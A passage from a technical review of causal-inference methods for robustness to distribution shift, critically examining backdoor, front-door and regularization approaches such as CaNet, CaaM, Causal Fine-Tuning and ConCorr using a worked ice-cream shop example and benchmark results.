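| Twitch, Spanish network | 66.1 | 67.5 (EERM) | 67.5 |
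| Twitch, French network | 52.6 | 52.8 (Mixup) | 53.6 |
| Twitch, English network | 63.2 | 63.2 (DANN) | 64.2 |
| Pubmed, new spurious features | 81.4 | 84.8 (SR-GNN) | 88.8 |

Mixup, which trains a network on blends of pairs of examples and involves no causal reasoning, closed most of the gap between ordinary training and CaNet on Cora. Switching from a GCN to an ordinary GAT, which scored 91.1%, also closed much of the gap. But Mixup barely helped on Citeseer and did worse than ordinary training on Pubmed.

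In the Arxiv task, the network assigns each paper to one of 40 categories after training on papers from 2005 to 2014. CaNet led by about 3 points on the first two test periods and by more than 10 on the last. In the Twitch task, which uses social networks from different regions, it led ordinary training by about one point.

The artificial features are a poor test of deconfounding. To create them, Wu and colleagues fed each node's label and environment index into a randomly initialized graph network and appended the output to the node's real features. The label therefore causes the spurious feature, and because the environment has no influence on the label, there is no common cause to adjust for. Even a model trained with perfect backdoor adjustment for the environment would keep using these features, because they predict the label within every training environment.

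### What the objective converges to

Maximizing the bound on observational data leads to P(Y|X) rather than the interventional distribution from which the derivation starts. Because Q(c|x) does not depend on the label, the prediction term for all training examples with the same input x is a weighted average of the experts' average log scores. An expert's average log score is highest when the expert predicts P(y|x), the frequency of each label among those examples. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the inferred contexts equal the prior. The objective is therefore at its maximum when every expert predicts P(Y|X) and the inferred contexts equal the prior.

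In the shop, two identical experts that both predict 0.84 and 0.16 have an average loss of 0.440. If the experts predict the true rates for each season and the prior is the true mix of seasons, the loss is at least 0.717, whatever the context estimator does. Training therefore favours the ordinary predictor, however much weight the KL divergence receives. The same is true if the network combines the experts' outputs before predicting, as CaseQ and CaNet do, because the combined prediction still depends only on the input.

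With enough data and flexible enough experts, both methods therefore converge on the same target as ordinary training. They can still do better when data are limited, because the experts and the penalty affect which of many well-fitting predictors training finds. But the causal derivation does not explain why that predictor should be closer to P(Y|do(X)).

Even if training recovered the true seasons, the deployed network would still weight its experts by Q(c|x), so for an ice-cream buyer it would give the ordinary prediction of 0.84. To obtain the backdoor formula's 0.6, it would have to make predictions without using its estimate of the context.

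There is also little reason to expect the inferred contexts to match real ones, because many different contexts can produce the same records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to say what an inferred context means in the real world. They show that the probabilities of CaseQ's contexts change over a sequence, and take this as evidence of a temporal shift. But the probabilities are computed from the history, so they would change whenever users' habits did, whether or not a hidden common cause was responsible.

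Methods such as CaNet treat a large collection of a graph's nodes and edges as a single variable. In *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this merging can make it impossible to draw any causal diagram that has the usual relation to the independences in the data. For instance, if one part of the merged variable influences another variable, and that variable influences a different part, the diagram would need arrows in both directions.

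They also built graphs with known causal relations and tested six networks on them, including CaNet. Adding confounders lowered accuracy, and holding the confounding part of the graph fixed almost restored it. When they wrongly treated some of the confounding part as causal, accuracy fell again, and fell further as the error grew. The successful intervention required knowing which parts of the graph were confounders, which CaNet's users do not know.

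### Capacity, ensembles and the KL penalty

If CaseQ and CaNet do not estimate P(Y|do(X)), they may instead perform better because they are larger and more flexible than the networks they extend. CaNet's results on held-out data from the training environments support this explanation. Extending a GCN with CaNet raised accuracy on these data from 85.8% to 95.2% on Citeseer and from 92.8% to 97.4% on Pubmed. Removing confounding cannot produce such a gain, because P(Y|X) is already the best target when the training and test distributions are the same. CaNet must therefore have approximated P(Y|X) better than the ordinary GCN, which did so poorly.

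Capacity is a less convincing explanation for the natural shifts. On Arxiv, CaNet's gain in accuracy was only 1.5 points within the training period, compared with 10.4 points on the most recent papers. On Twitch, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary GCN on the training networks (75.1 against 75.4) but higher on all three new networks.

Yang and colleagues tested the capacity explanation on two other kinds of data, badges awarded to Stack Overflow users and faults in cash machines. They compared CaseQ with two ensembles of the same size. One gave equal weight to the outputs of its units, and the other was a mixture of experts with a learned gate in each layer. Both ensembles did little better than a single model and deteriorated sharply as the time gap grew. CaseQ was the most accurate at every gap. On these data, neither size nor input-dependent weights can account for the gain. The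 KL penalty is the most obvious remaining difference, although CaseQ's branching units also differ from the gates in the ensemble.

In CaNet's ablations, removing the penalty lowered accuracy on new data from Cora and Arxiv. Replacing the uniform prior with one computed from random inputs, as in CaseQ, also lowered accuracy on Arxiv. Wu and colleagues suggest that the uniform prior works better because it pushes the network to use all the experts equally. If so, the prior is useful as a regularizer, whether or not it matches the true frequencies of the contexts.

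In another ablation on Arxiv, Wu and colleagues replaced the context estimator with equal weights on all K branches, which are the weights the backdoor formula would use with a uniform prior. Accuracy fell clearly. In the GCN version, however, weighting the branches equally is the same as averaging their weight matrices, which leaves an ordinary GCN with one matrix for each role, so the comparison is not a clean test of backdoor weighting. It does show that CaNet benefits from letting the input determine the branch weights, a dependence that backdoor adjustment removes.

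Most plausibly, the penalty prevents the estimator from assigning each expert a narrow set of inputs. Every expert then learns from a wider range of examples and may be less likely to rely on peculiarities of a few. This would help under some distribution shifts even if the estimator did not recover the hidden context, but neither paper tests this effect separately.

### Splitting images by context: CaaM

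With images, an alternative to inferring a context inside the predictor is to divide the training set into groups and treat each group as a context. A classifier trained on birds that mostly stand on the ground may use the ground to recognize them. If every training image in a group shows the ground, it no longer helps to tell birds from bears within that group. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, describe such splitting as a form of backdoor adjustment, with each split t taking the place of a context:

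P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_t P(Y|X, t) P(t)

One of the two problems they identify with splits based on human labels is a failure of positivity. Hardly any photographs show fish in the sky, so a split for the sky contains no examples from which to learn about fish. In their experiments, the accuracy of three existing methods was fairly stable with two to four splits but dropped sharply when each context had its own split.

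Merging contexts into larger splits avoids empty combinations but can cause the other problem, over-adjustment, which means adjusting for something on the causal path from the input to the label. One of their merged splits combined sky and grass, and all the birds pictured in the sky had their wings spread. The split was therefore associated with wing shape as well as background, so a classifier trained to ignore differences between splits also learned to ignore wings. Similarly, if ice cream increased T-shirt sales only by bringing customers past the T-shirt rack, adjusting for who passed the rack would reduce the estimated effect of ice cream from 0.2 to zero.

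The paper's formal account of over-adjustment is less convincing. It attributes the error to the weights P(m|x, s)P(s), where s is the context and m is a feature such as wings. But summing over m with these weights gives Σ_s P(y|x, s)P(s), the correct backdoor formula for s. The error arises when the split into contexts also uses m. The formula then weights wings by how common they are in the training set, whether or not the image shows any.

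Their method, CaaM, learns the splits instead of taking them from labels. It uses two complementary attention maps, so that any part of the image that receives high weight in one receives low weight in the other. One is meant to capture the object and the other the context. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the splits fixed, train both maps and their classifiers. The loss for the object classifier includes a penalty if the best classifier differs from one split to another.
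2. With the maps fixed, reassign images to splits so that the relation between the context features and the label differs as much as possible between splits.

The final predictions use only the object features. The penalty is essential because, without it, the losses from the separate splits would add up to the ordinary training loss. The penalty also makes the method different from backdoor adjustment. In the shop, the T-shirt rate for ice-cream buyers is 0.9 in summer and 0.3 in winter, so no prediction based on ice cream alone is correct in both seasons. A strict requirement of invariance would rule out both the interventional prediction of 0.6 and the ordinary prediction.

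The table gives test accuracy with ResNet18, a standard image network. NICO contains photographs of animals in labelled contexts, and in this version three of the ten contexts for each animal appeared only in the test set. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to misclassify. The supplied splits came from human labels for NICO and from clusters of image textures for ImageNet.

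| Method | Splits | NICO | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 42.6 | 33.7 |
| Mixup | none | 41.5 | 37.7 |
| IRM | supplied | 41.5 | 33.5 |
| Unshuffle | supplied | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| CaaM | supplied | 45.8 | 35.6 |
| CaaM | learned | 46.6 | 38.6 |

Learned splits did better than supplied ones. With random splits, accuracy on NICO was 43.4%, so most of the gain depended on how CaaM split the data. The gain was larger for rare contexts than for common ones, as expected if the method reduced reliance on the background. But accuracy also rose substantially in common contexts, so better general recognition probably contributed. Mixup came within a point of CaaM on ImageNet-A, though it did not improve accuracy on NICO.

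### Reweighting by context: IRMCon-IPW

Another use of an estimated context is to reweight the training examples. In the shop example, each customer gets a weight of 1/P(x|c), where P(x|c) is the probability of that customer's ice-cream choice in that season. The 450 summer buyers of ice cream each get a weight of 1/0.9 and the 50 winter buyers each get 1/0.1, so each group counts as 500 customers. The weighted T-shirt rate is then (405/0.9 + 15/0.1)/1,000 = 0.6 among ice-cream buyers and 0.4 among other customers. Ordinary training on the weighted data therefore converges on the interventional predictor, provided that the weights are correct.

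Context is difficult to estimate when it hasn't been recorded. Earlier methods trained a deliberately biased classifier and treated its mistakes as a sign that an image's context was unusual for its class. In *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) object that a classifier can also make mistakes because the object is hard to recognize. Their method, IRMCon, estimates context by training a network to tell images of the same class apart, which requires using features that vary within the class, such as the background. A penalty favors features that do this equally well in every class. Grass, for example, distinguishes some pictures of dogs from others, and does the same for cats.

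The full method, IRMCon-IPW, then trains a classifier to predict the class from these context features alone. An image gets a low weight if the classifier succeeds, because its context is typical of the class, and a higher weight if the classifier fails, because the combination is unusual. These weights depend on how well the context predicts the label, so they resemble 1/P(y|c) more than 1/P(x|c). In the shop example, weights of 1/P(y|c) would give predictions of 0.585 and 0.415, which are close but not equal to the interventional values of 0.6 and 0.4.

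Qi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Each digit usually had its own colour in training, but the test colours were random. They also used BAR, a set of photographs of human actions in typical places, and PACS, in which the test images come from a new style such as sketches. LfF is an earlier method that relies on the mistakes of a biased classifier.

| Test | Ordinary training | LfF | IRMCon-IPW |
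|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.9% with the usual colour | 20.4 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Digits, 95% with the usual colour | 85.7 | 86.8 | 92.2 |
| BAR, 99% in the usual place | 52.9 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
| BAR, 95% in the usual place | 65.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 |
| PACS, average over four styles | 54.3 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

The gain was very large for digits with an almost perfect association between colour and label, but only 1 to 3 points for photographs and new styles. LfF did worse than ordinary training on BAR and PACS, which supports the argument that a poor estimate of the context can do harm. On digits with no association between colour and label, earlier reweighting methods also did much worse than ordinary training, while IRMCon-IPW matched it. For every method, Qi and colleagues chose the best version of the model using a fifth of the unbiased test set, and such data might not be available in a real application.

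The method fails when a context occurs with only one class. In BAR, swimming pools appear almost only with diving, so the network cannot learn that a pool is context and not part of the action. Even a perfect context estimate would not help, because there would be no pictures of other actions at a pool to weight more heavily. Qi and colleagues conclude that such cases require outside knowledge.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

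Later graph methods mostly still adjust for inferred contexts but produce them differently. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) estimates a distribution of contexts, samples artificial ones from it, and uses them with the observed contexts in its interventions. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) combines predictions from the supposedly stable part of a graph with predictions from generated contexts, and keeps a KL penalty on the contexts. *CGRL* (2026) again treats the environment as a common cause of graph and label, and adds a loss for reconstructing the input. Sampling more contexts from a learned distribution can make training more varied, but it adds no information about which contexts exist outside the data.

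Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, extend the approach to numerical labels, such as the solubility of a molecule. Their network separates each graph into a causal part and a confounding part, then combines the causal part of one graph with the confounding part of another, chosen at random. They train the network to make the combination resemble the graph that supplied the causal part. They call this an implicit form of backdoor adjustment. Unlike some earlier methods, theirs allows the confounding part to be useful for prediction. Molecular weight, for example, does not cause toxicity but is strongly correlated with it.

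On a solubility benchmark with new molecular structures, the method reduced the mean absolute error from 0.166 to 0.105. On molecules like those in training, the error fell from 0.119 to 0.051. This is a larger proportional improvement, so much of the gain must come from something other than removing confounding. In ten tests on chemical reactions, the method had a lower error than ordinary training in seven and a slightly higher error in three.

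CILER, a recommender system from August 2026, moves furthest from the original approach. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) first proves that records of users' choices do not determine the hidden context or which preferences depend on it. It then assumes that recorded user features determine which distribution in a specified family the context follows, and that the context influences preferences through a polynomial. If these assumptions are correct and the user features vary enough, the data determine the context-dependent part of the preferences, up to the order of its components and an invertible, possibly nonlinear transformation of each one.

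CILER averages its predictions over the contexts that are likely for a particular user instead of estimating P(Y|do(X)), so it keeps the evidence that backdoor adjustment discards. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove that the excess loss in a new environment is small if the inferred distribution of contexts is accurate. In tests against thirteen other methods on three data sets, CILER ranked first on all twelve measures of performance under shift.

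The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of user features, within the range seen in training. The relation between those features and the context must stay the same, as must the context's influence on preferences. A shop that recorded the temperature could use such a model in a year with more cold days, but not after a promotion changed what customers buy in cold weather.

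## Front-door adjustment through a mediating representation

CaseQ and CaNet are designed to infer the hidden context. Front-door adjustment uses a mediator instead of inferring the context. The mediator is an observed variable M on the causal path from the input to the label.

### The front-door formula

Suppose ice cream raises T-shirt sales only because the ice-cream counter stands beside the T-shirt rack, and a camera records whether each customer passes the rack (M = 1) or not (M = 0). In either season, 75% of ice-cream buyers and 25% of other customers pass it. The probability of buying a T-shirt is 0.4M + 0.6C, where the season C is 1 in summer and 0 otherwise. These numbers reproduce the purchase probabilities in the original shop. For example, a summer customer with an ice cream buys a T-shirt with probability 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. With X for buying ice cream and Y for buying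 a T-shirt, the diagram is X → M → Y, and C influences X and Y but not M.

The derivation has two steps, one for each arrow. The only backdoor path from X to M is X ← C → Y ← M, and the collider Y blocks it. The effect of X on M is therefore the same as the association between them:

P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x)

From M to Y there is an open backdoor path, M ← X ← C → Y, but X is recorded and blocks it. The backdoor formula, with X as the variable to adjust for, gives

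P(y|do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y|m, x′) P(x′)

Here x′ ranges over every input value, whatever this particular customer bought. Because setting X changes Y only by changing M, the two effects can be chained:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m, x′) P(x′)

This is the front-door formula, and every term in it can be estimated without data on the season. The shop's records contain the following T-shirt rates:

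| Customers | Passed the rack | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bought ice cream | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Bought none | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Equal average of the two rows | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The formula gives the correct interventional value in both cases. If the shop gives everyone an ice cream, the result is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.6. If it gives no one an ice cream, the result is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.4.

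Pearl's front-door criterion states three conditions under which the formula is valid:

1. M lies on every directed path from X to Y.
2. No backdoor path from X to M is open.
3. X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The first condition fails if eating ice cream also puts customers in a holiday mood that makes them more likely to buy T-shirts wherever they walk. The second fails if the exit used in summer leads past the rack, because the season then influences M as well as X. The third fails if people who already want a T-shirt go looking for the rack.

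Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that only the first condition is necessary. Their proof considers a supposed mediator that is unrelated to both the input and the label, in which case the formula returns P(y) for every input. If the shop's manager used payment by card as the mediator, the answer would be 0.5 with or without ice cream. They also prove that a weaker set of conditions is enough. It keeps the requirement that no backdoor path from X to M is open, and replaces the other two with the requirement that conditioning on M blocks every path from X to Y that begins with an arrow out of X.

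The formula also needs a form of positivity. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) requires the mediator values in the formula to occur under both treatments. If every ice-cream buyer passed the rack and nobody else did, the records would not show how often people without ice cream buy a T-shirt after passing it.

Few variables satisfy all the front-door conditions. According to *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), empirical researchers have rarely applied the criterion, and it is almost absent from the social sciences.

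### Can a learned representation be a mediator?

Machine-learning methods usually have no separately measured mediator, so they use a representation, a list of numbers that a network computes from the input X. This makes the front-door conditions on the causal diagram easy to meet. A representation computed from X alone has no other cause, so no hidden variable can affect both it and X, and holding X fixed blocks every backdoor path from it to the label Y. The first condition, that the mediator carries all of X's effect on Y, holds if the representation keeps everything in the input that influences the label. An exact copy of the input would therefore meet all the conditions.

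Positivity is the obstacle. Each input has only one representation, so the data never show the representation of one input together with a different input x′ that has another representation. Suppose that M is a copy of X in the shop and a model has the form

P(Y=1|M, X′) = a + bM + cX′

In the records M and X′ are always equal, so the model fits whenever a = 0.16 and b + c = 0.68. After averaging over X′, the estimated difference between ice-cream buyers and other customers is b. The true effect is 0.2, but b = 0 and b = 0.68 fit the records as well as b = 0.2 does. The estimate therefore depends on how the model splits 0.68 between b and c, which the data do not determine.

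The methods below therefore also assume that an input consists of stable features M, which influence the label, and low-level features L, through which the confounding passes. Averaging over L makes sense if every combination of M and L can occur. This replaces a condition about a recorded variable with one about how to divide a text or an image, for which there is less theory. *Operationalizing Complex Causes* (2021) argues that existing causal theory largely fails to handle causes with many internal parts that nobody can control perfectly.

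### Causal Fine-Tuning

Yu and colleagues presented Causal Fine-Tuning at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It adapts BERT, a 2019 network that converts text into vectors, to a labelled task such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. Yu and colleagues write C for the stable features, but we write M because C denotes the hidden context here.

The method has four parts:

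1. One copy of BERT stays frozen while ordinary fine-tuning adjusts another. The two copies give two views of each text.
2. A small network computes M from either view. Its loss penalizes differences between the two results and rewards high entropy, since otherwise the network could remove all differences by giving every text the same features.
3. Another small network computes L from the embedding layer, where BERT has not yet combined the words. It uses the average of ten consecutive patches of the text.
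4. A classifier predicts the label from a text's own M and the L of another text in the same batch. At test time the method shuffles L within the batch 20 times and averages the predictions.

The frozen copy is needed only in training. The average approximates

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_l′ P(y|m, l′) P(l′)

This is the second step of the front-door derivation, with L in place of the input. The first step is unnecessary because the text determines M.

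To support the formula, Yu and colleagues assume that the low-level features influence the label only through M, although a hidden cause may link them to the label. They also assume that anything the two views share comes from M, and that a change of environment affects only features specific to the fine-tuned view. To recover M, they use a theorem from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). That paper defines recovering the content as learning features that contain all and only the information in the true content, so that an invertible function converts one into the other.

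Yu and colleagues regard their causal diagram only as a scaffold, so they describe the learned M as a proxy for the stable component and use experiments to test whether predictions are robust. This is a reasonable way to design an algorithm, but it means the theorem does not guarantee that the trained network estimates P(Y|do(X)).

There are two reasons to doubt that it does. Both copies of BERT read the same text, so a misleading word can appear in both views and pass for a stable feature. The role of L is also unclear, because the main text describes it as capturing the cues that shift, while an appendix defines it as the low-level features common to all environments.

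Another problem is that the published algorithm shuffles during training, so the classifier learns from each text's M and label together with the L of a random text. That L contains no information about the label, so with enough data the best classifier ignores it and predicts P(Y|M). In the shop, pairing each customer's rack visit with a random customer's ice-cream choice would teach a model the ordinary rates for people who did and did not pass the rack, 0.82 and 0.18, instead of the front-door values, 0.70 and 0.30. To obtain the front-door values, the model must first learn from each customer's own rack visit and ice-cream choice, and only then average over the ice-cream choices.

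### Tests with misleading cues in text

Yu and colleagues sampled 5,000 reviews per class, a fifth of them for validation, and inserted a cue after the words "the" and "and". In the main test, which used the site names described earlier, the cue matched the label in 90% of training texts. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over five runs, for each match rate in the test texts.

| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
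|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| The same, with identical views | 91.2 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 37.2 |
| Stable features only | 91.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Both kinds of feature, no shuffling | 90.0 | 71.3 | 52.7 | 34.0 | 15.1 |
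| Low-level features only | 89.8 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 32.0 | 12.6 |

Weight averaging takes the mean of a network's weights at several points in training and involves no causal reasoning. Causal Fine-Tuning beat it by 1.8 points when the cue matched 10% of the time. At 70% and 50%, the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.97 and 0.62). Yu and colleagues did not report tests at 30% and 10% because, they said, the margins were very large. That is true of the margin over standard fine-tuning, but not the one over weight averaging.

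Each method's score falls almost linearly as the cue becomes less reliable, so we can estimate its accuracy on texts where the cue agrees with the label and on texts where it conflicts. If we treat F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable for two equally common labels, Causal Fine-Tuning gets about 96% of the agreeing texts and 44% of the conflicting texts right, compared with 97% and 42% for weight averaging and 98% and 31% for standard fine-tuning. Causal Fine-Tuning therefore relies less on the cue than standard fine-tuning, but the cue still misleads it on more than half of the conflicting texts.

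In the identical-view control, Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen view with a second copy of the fine-tuned one. The gain disappeared, so shuffling alone does not explain it. Comparing the two views without L produced 4.5 points of the 11.4-point gain at 10%, and adding shuffled low-level features produced the rest. If the classifier learns to ignore those features in the long run, they may help by adding noise that discourages overfitting.

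The frozen view also contains the cue. A linear classifier trained on it scored 87.8 when the cue matched 90% of the time and 15.3 when it matched 10% of the time, so it relied on the site name even more than standard fine-tuning did. Comparing the views evidently helps, but this result does not fit the theorem's explanation that their common part excludes the cue.

The choice of layer for L mattered less than the theory suggests. In a separate set of three runs, features from the embedding layer gave a score of 49.4 at 10%, and features from BERT's last layer, which are hardly low-level, gave 46.8. Standard fine-tuning scored 38.0, so the last-layer features kept most of the gain.

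The second test used meaningless suffixes on "the" and "and" as the cue. When the cue matched 10% of the time, weight averaging beat Causal Fine-Tuning by 62.9 to 58.4 on Yelp reviews and by 59.8 to 56.4 on Amazon reviews. Standard fine-tuning scored about 49 on both. Yu and colleagues then increased the injected noise in the Amazon data. At four times the original level, Causal Fine-Tuning led by 42.4 to 41.2. At eight times, it led by only 0.06 points at the 10% match rate and by less than a point at every other rate. They conclude that modelling the causal structure becomes more useful as the shift grows, but such small margins give that conclusion little support.

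The suffixes also don't reproduce the problem that the method addresses. Yu and colleagues chose each suffix according to the label, so the label caused the cue and there was no hidden common cause. They say their tests deliberately violate the idealized causal model. A good score is therefore useful evidence of robustness to a misleading cue, but not evidence that the method removes confounding.

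### Style transfer and transportability for images

With images, an algorithm can create combinations of content and background style that the data lack. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, treat an image's meaning as the mediator and another image's style as x′. One of their two techniques encodes both images as feature maps, then gives each channel of the first the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the second:

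z_new = μ(z′) + σ(z′) × (z − μ(z))/σ(z)

A decoder turns the result into an image, such as the same elephant in the style of a cartoon. The other technique uses the Fourier transform to keep the first image's phase and mix in the second's amplitude. The classifier averages its predictions over the original and several restyled versions, both in training and at test time.

Mao and colleagues give their classifier a representation of the image to be classified and small patches from another image, without generating new images. A low-capacity branch of the network processes the patches, which show colour and texture but not overall shape. The authors intend this branch to learn the spurious features, leaving the representation to supply the shape. At test time, the method averages over ten samples of the representation and 256 random images for each sample.

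The resulting formula looks identical to the front-door formula, but Mao and colleagues say in a footnote that their representation is "not exactly a mediator". It stands in for the input as well as for its causal features. They derive the formula from three other assumptions: that an image divides into causal and spurious factors, that the representation preserves the causal ones, and that the classifier takes the causal factors only from the representation and the spurious ones only from the patches. The architecture encourages the classifier to use the representation and patches this way but can't ensure it.

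Their training procedure pairs the representation with patches from an image of the same class, so the patches keep their association with the label. The equivalent in the shop is to pair each rack visit with the ice-cream choice of a customer who made the same T-shirt decision. A model trained this way and then averaged over ice-cream choices would predict 0.71 and 0.29, close to the front-door values of 0.70 and 0.30. This pairing is not exact in general, but here it is much better than shuffling without regard to the label.

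The table compares each full method with a version that omits the averaging at test time. All figures are accuracy percentages on shifted data.

| Method and test | Ordinary training | Without averaging | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, PACS | 79.5 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Mao and colleagues, coloured digits | 8.3 | 38.8 | 51.4 |
| Mao and colleagues, waterbirds (worst group) | 52.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
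| Mao and colleagues, ImageNet renditions | 37.8 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Mao and colleagues, ImageNet sketches | 27.4 | 24.9 | 29.5 |

On PACS, most of the gain came from training on restyled images. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way reached 84.8%. Averaging in training added 0.1 points, and averaging at test time added another 1.9. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that style transfer helps by converting an unfamiliar test image into a style the classifier knows. That conversion would help even if no hidden context had influenced the training data. They also found that accuracy fell when the transfer was too strong, because the images lost content, so a restyled image is a valid substitute only if the transfer preserves its content.

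Methods that use the front-door formula can perform quite differently depending on how they estimate it. CICF, which estimates it with meta-learning, scored 81.9% on PACS, almost five points below Nguyen and colleagues' method. Their method also beat CIRL, another causal method, by 0.5 points on PACS. CIRL's published scores were higher than theirs on photographs of household objects (67.1 against 66.4) and on digits (82.5 against 81.3), but Nguyen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores in ten attempts, and their method beat the reruns.

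Mao and colleagues' gains were large where the experimenters had built the association into the data. On the digits, accuracy on unshifted data fell from 99.5% to 82.9% because the method gave up a cue that was reliable there. On waterbirds, the method slightly outscored Group-DRO, which was given the background of each training image. On the ImageNet tests, which use drawings and sketches of familiar objects, the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points with the representation shown, which came from a network called SimCLR. These two tests had no separate validation set, so the figures are the best scores reached on the evaluation images and are probably somewhat optimistic.

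The version of Mao and colleagues' method without averaging used one sample of the representation and one other image. A single random image adds noise to the prediction, and averaging over 256 images reduces it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less noise rather than less confounding. A comparison with an ordinary ensemble that makes the same number of predictions would help separate the two effects.

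### From BERT to current models

The BERT model in these tests has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Yu and colleagues found that the gap between their method and standard fine-tuning narrowed as the training set grew, and became insignificant near 7,000 examples per class. A larger model that has already learned to judge sentiment might reach that point with far fewer examples. Yu and colleagues also remark that foundation models often resist such perturbations, and that misleading one with an inserted cue can take some effort.

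The method may also work less well when fine-tuning barely changes the model. The frozen and fine-tuned views would then be nearly the same, and the identical-view control suggests that the benefit would be small. A language model used through instructions alone has no fine-tuned copy, so it has no second view. The paper's experiments cover neither case.

*Bridge* (2026) applies front-door adjustment to vision foundation models. To avoid computing the full double sum, it approximates the front-door formula using the average of the mediator for the current image and the average of the input over the data. In a linear model, the second average adds the same constant to every prediction, so the effect of the adjustment depends on how training split the weight between the mediator and the input, as in the copied-input example.

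For language models, *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, as the mediator. The paper acknowledges that the chain of thought is not a valid mediator when other observed variables interact with it, and therefore conditions on those variables. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) considers the standard front-door criterion inapplicable to its task because the query is fixed and cannot be varied like a treatment, and proposes a modified formula.

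Reasoning text has an advantage over BERT's features because an experimenter can read and edit it. But a language model normally has access to the query when it writes the answer, so the query can influence the answer directly, which would violate the one condition that Wu and Robeva prove indispensable. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the reasoning fixed and changing the query. If the answer changes, the reasoning does not carry the query's whole effect.

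## Causal regularization in linear models

Causal regularization adds a penalty to the training loss that makes the predictor rely less on confounded associations. This is a more modest goal than that of backdoor and front-door methods, which are meant to compute P(Y|do(X)) directly. The size of the penalty determines how much training accuracy the analyst gives up for stability on other distributions. Exact results about the effect of such a penalty exist for linear models, but they are rare for related penalties used with neural networks, such as IRM.

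### Confounding as a kind of overfitting

Ridge regression and the lasso are the standard penalties against overfitting. Ridge adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error, and the lasso adds λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Both shrink the coefficients towards zero. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, argued that the same shrinkage can reduce confounding bias, even with unlimited data, when overfitting is no longer a problem.

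With a single input, the ridge slope is Cov(X, Y)/(Var(X) + λ). In the ice-cream shop this is 0.17/(0.25 + λ), so λ = 0 gives the ordinary slope of 0.68 and λ = 0.6 gives the true effect of 0.2. But the two other shops with the same sales records had true effects of 0.68 and zero, so they would need λ = 0 and an infinite λ, respectively. Justifying shrinkage therefore requires an assumption about how confounding usually arises.

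Janzing writes Y = Xa + E, where a contains the causal coefficients and E is everything else that affects Y. Least squares converges on

a + Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XE

where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_XE contains their covariances with E. In a small unconfounded sample, the corresponding error term differs from zero because inputs and error correlate by chance. Under confounding, it is the omitted-variable bias. Janzing supposes that the context consists of ℓ independent, normally distributed sources, and that nature mixes them at random to produce X and again at random to produce E. If the mixing coefficients have the same distribution as the observations in a sample would, the confounding error has exactly the distribution of the overfitting error in an unconfounded sample of ℓ examples. A penalty that reduces one therefore reduces the other.

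Random mixing is a strong assumption because it means that the context's influence on Y has no systematic relation to its influence on X. The shop example violates it because the season is the only source, and hot weather raises both purchases. Janzing asks readers not to quote the claim without its assumptions.

The analogy also has a Bayesian form. If the causal coefficients have independent normal priors with variance τ², and the part of E that is a linear combination of the inputs has a normal prior with variance σ², the most probable coefficients are the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². Ordinary cross-validation cannot find this λ, because the held-out examples contain the same confounding as the training examples. Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, instead estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the fitted coefficient vector. Under random mixing, confounding pushes this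 vector towards low-variance combinations of inputs. ConCorr then chooses λ so that the coefficient vector has the length that the estimated confounding implies.

Janzing simulated confounded data with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples, and compared each method's coefficients with two baselines, unpenalized regression and setting every coefficient to zero. ConCorr with a ridge penalty clearly beat both baselines in 69% of runs and was clearly worse than at least one of them in 8%. For ridge with cross-validation, the figures were 8% and 56%. These simulations followed a model close to the one ConCorr assumes.

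Experiments on real data also gave ConCorr some support. Janzing predicted the taste of red wines from their ingredients, then removed alcohol from the data to make it a hidden context. Janzing treated the coefficients from the regression with alcohol as the truth, and by that standard ConCorr reduced the relative squared error from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso, while cross-validation left it near 0.8. The ingredients had first been rescaled to equal variance, which can change ConCorr's result. In twelve light-sensor experiments confounded by a random voltage that drove two lamps, ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in three and never did worse.

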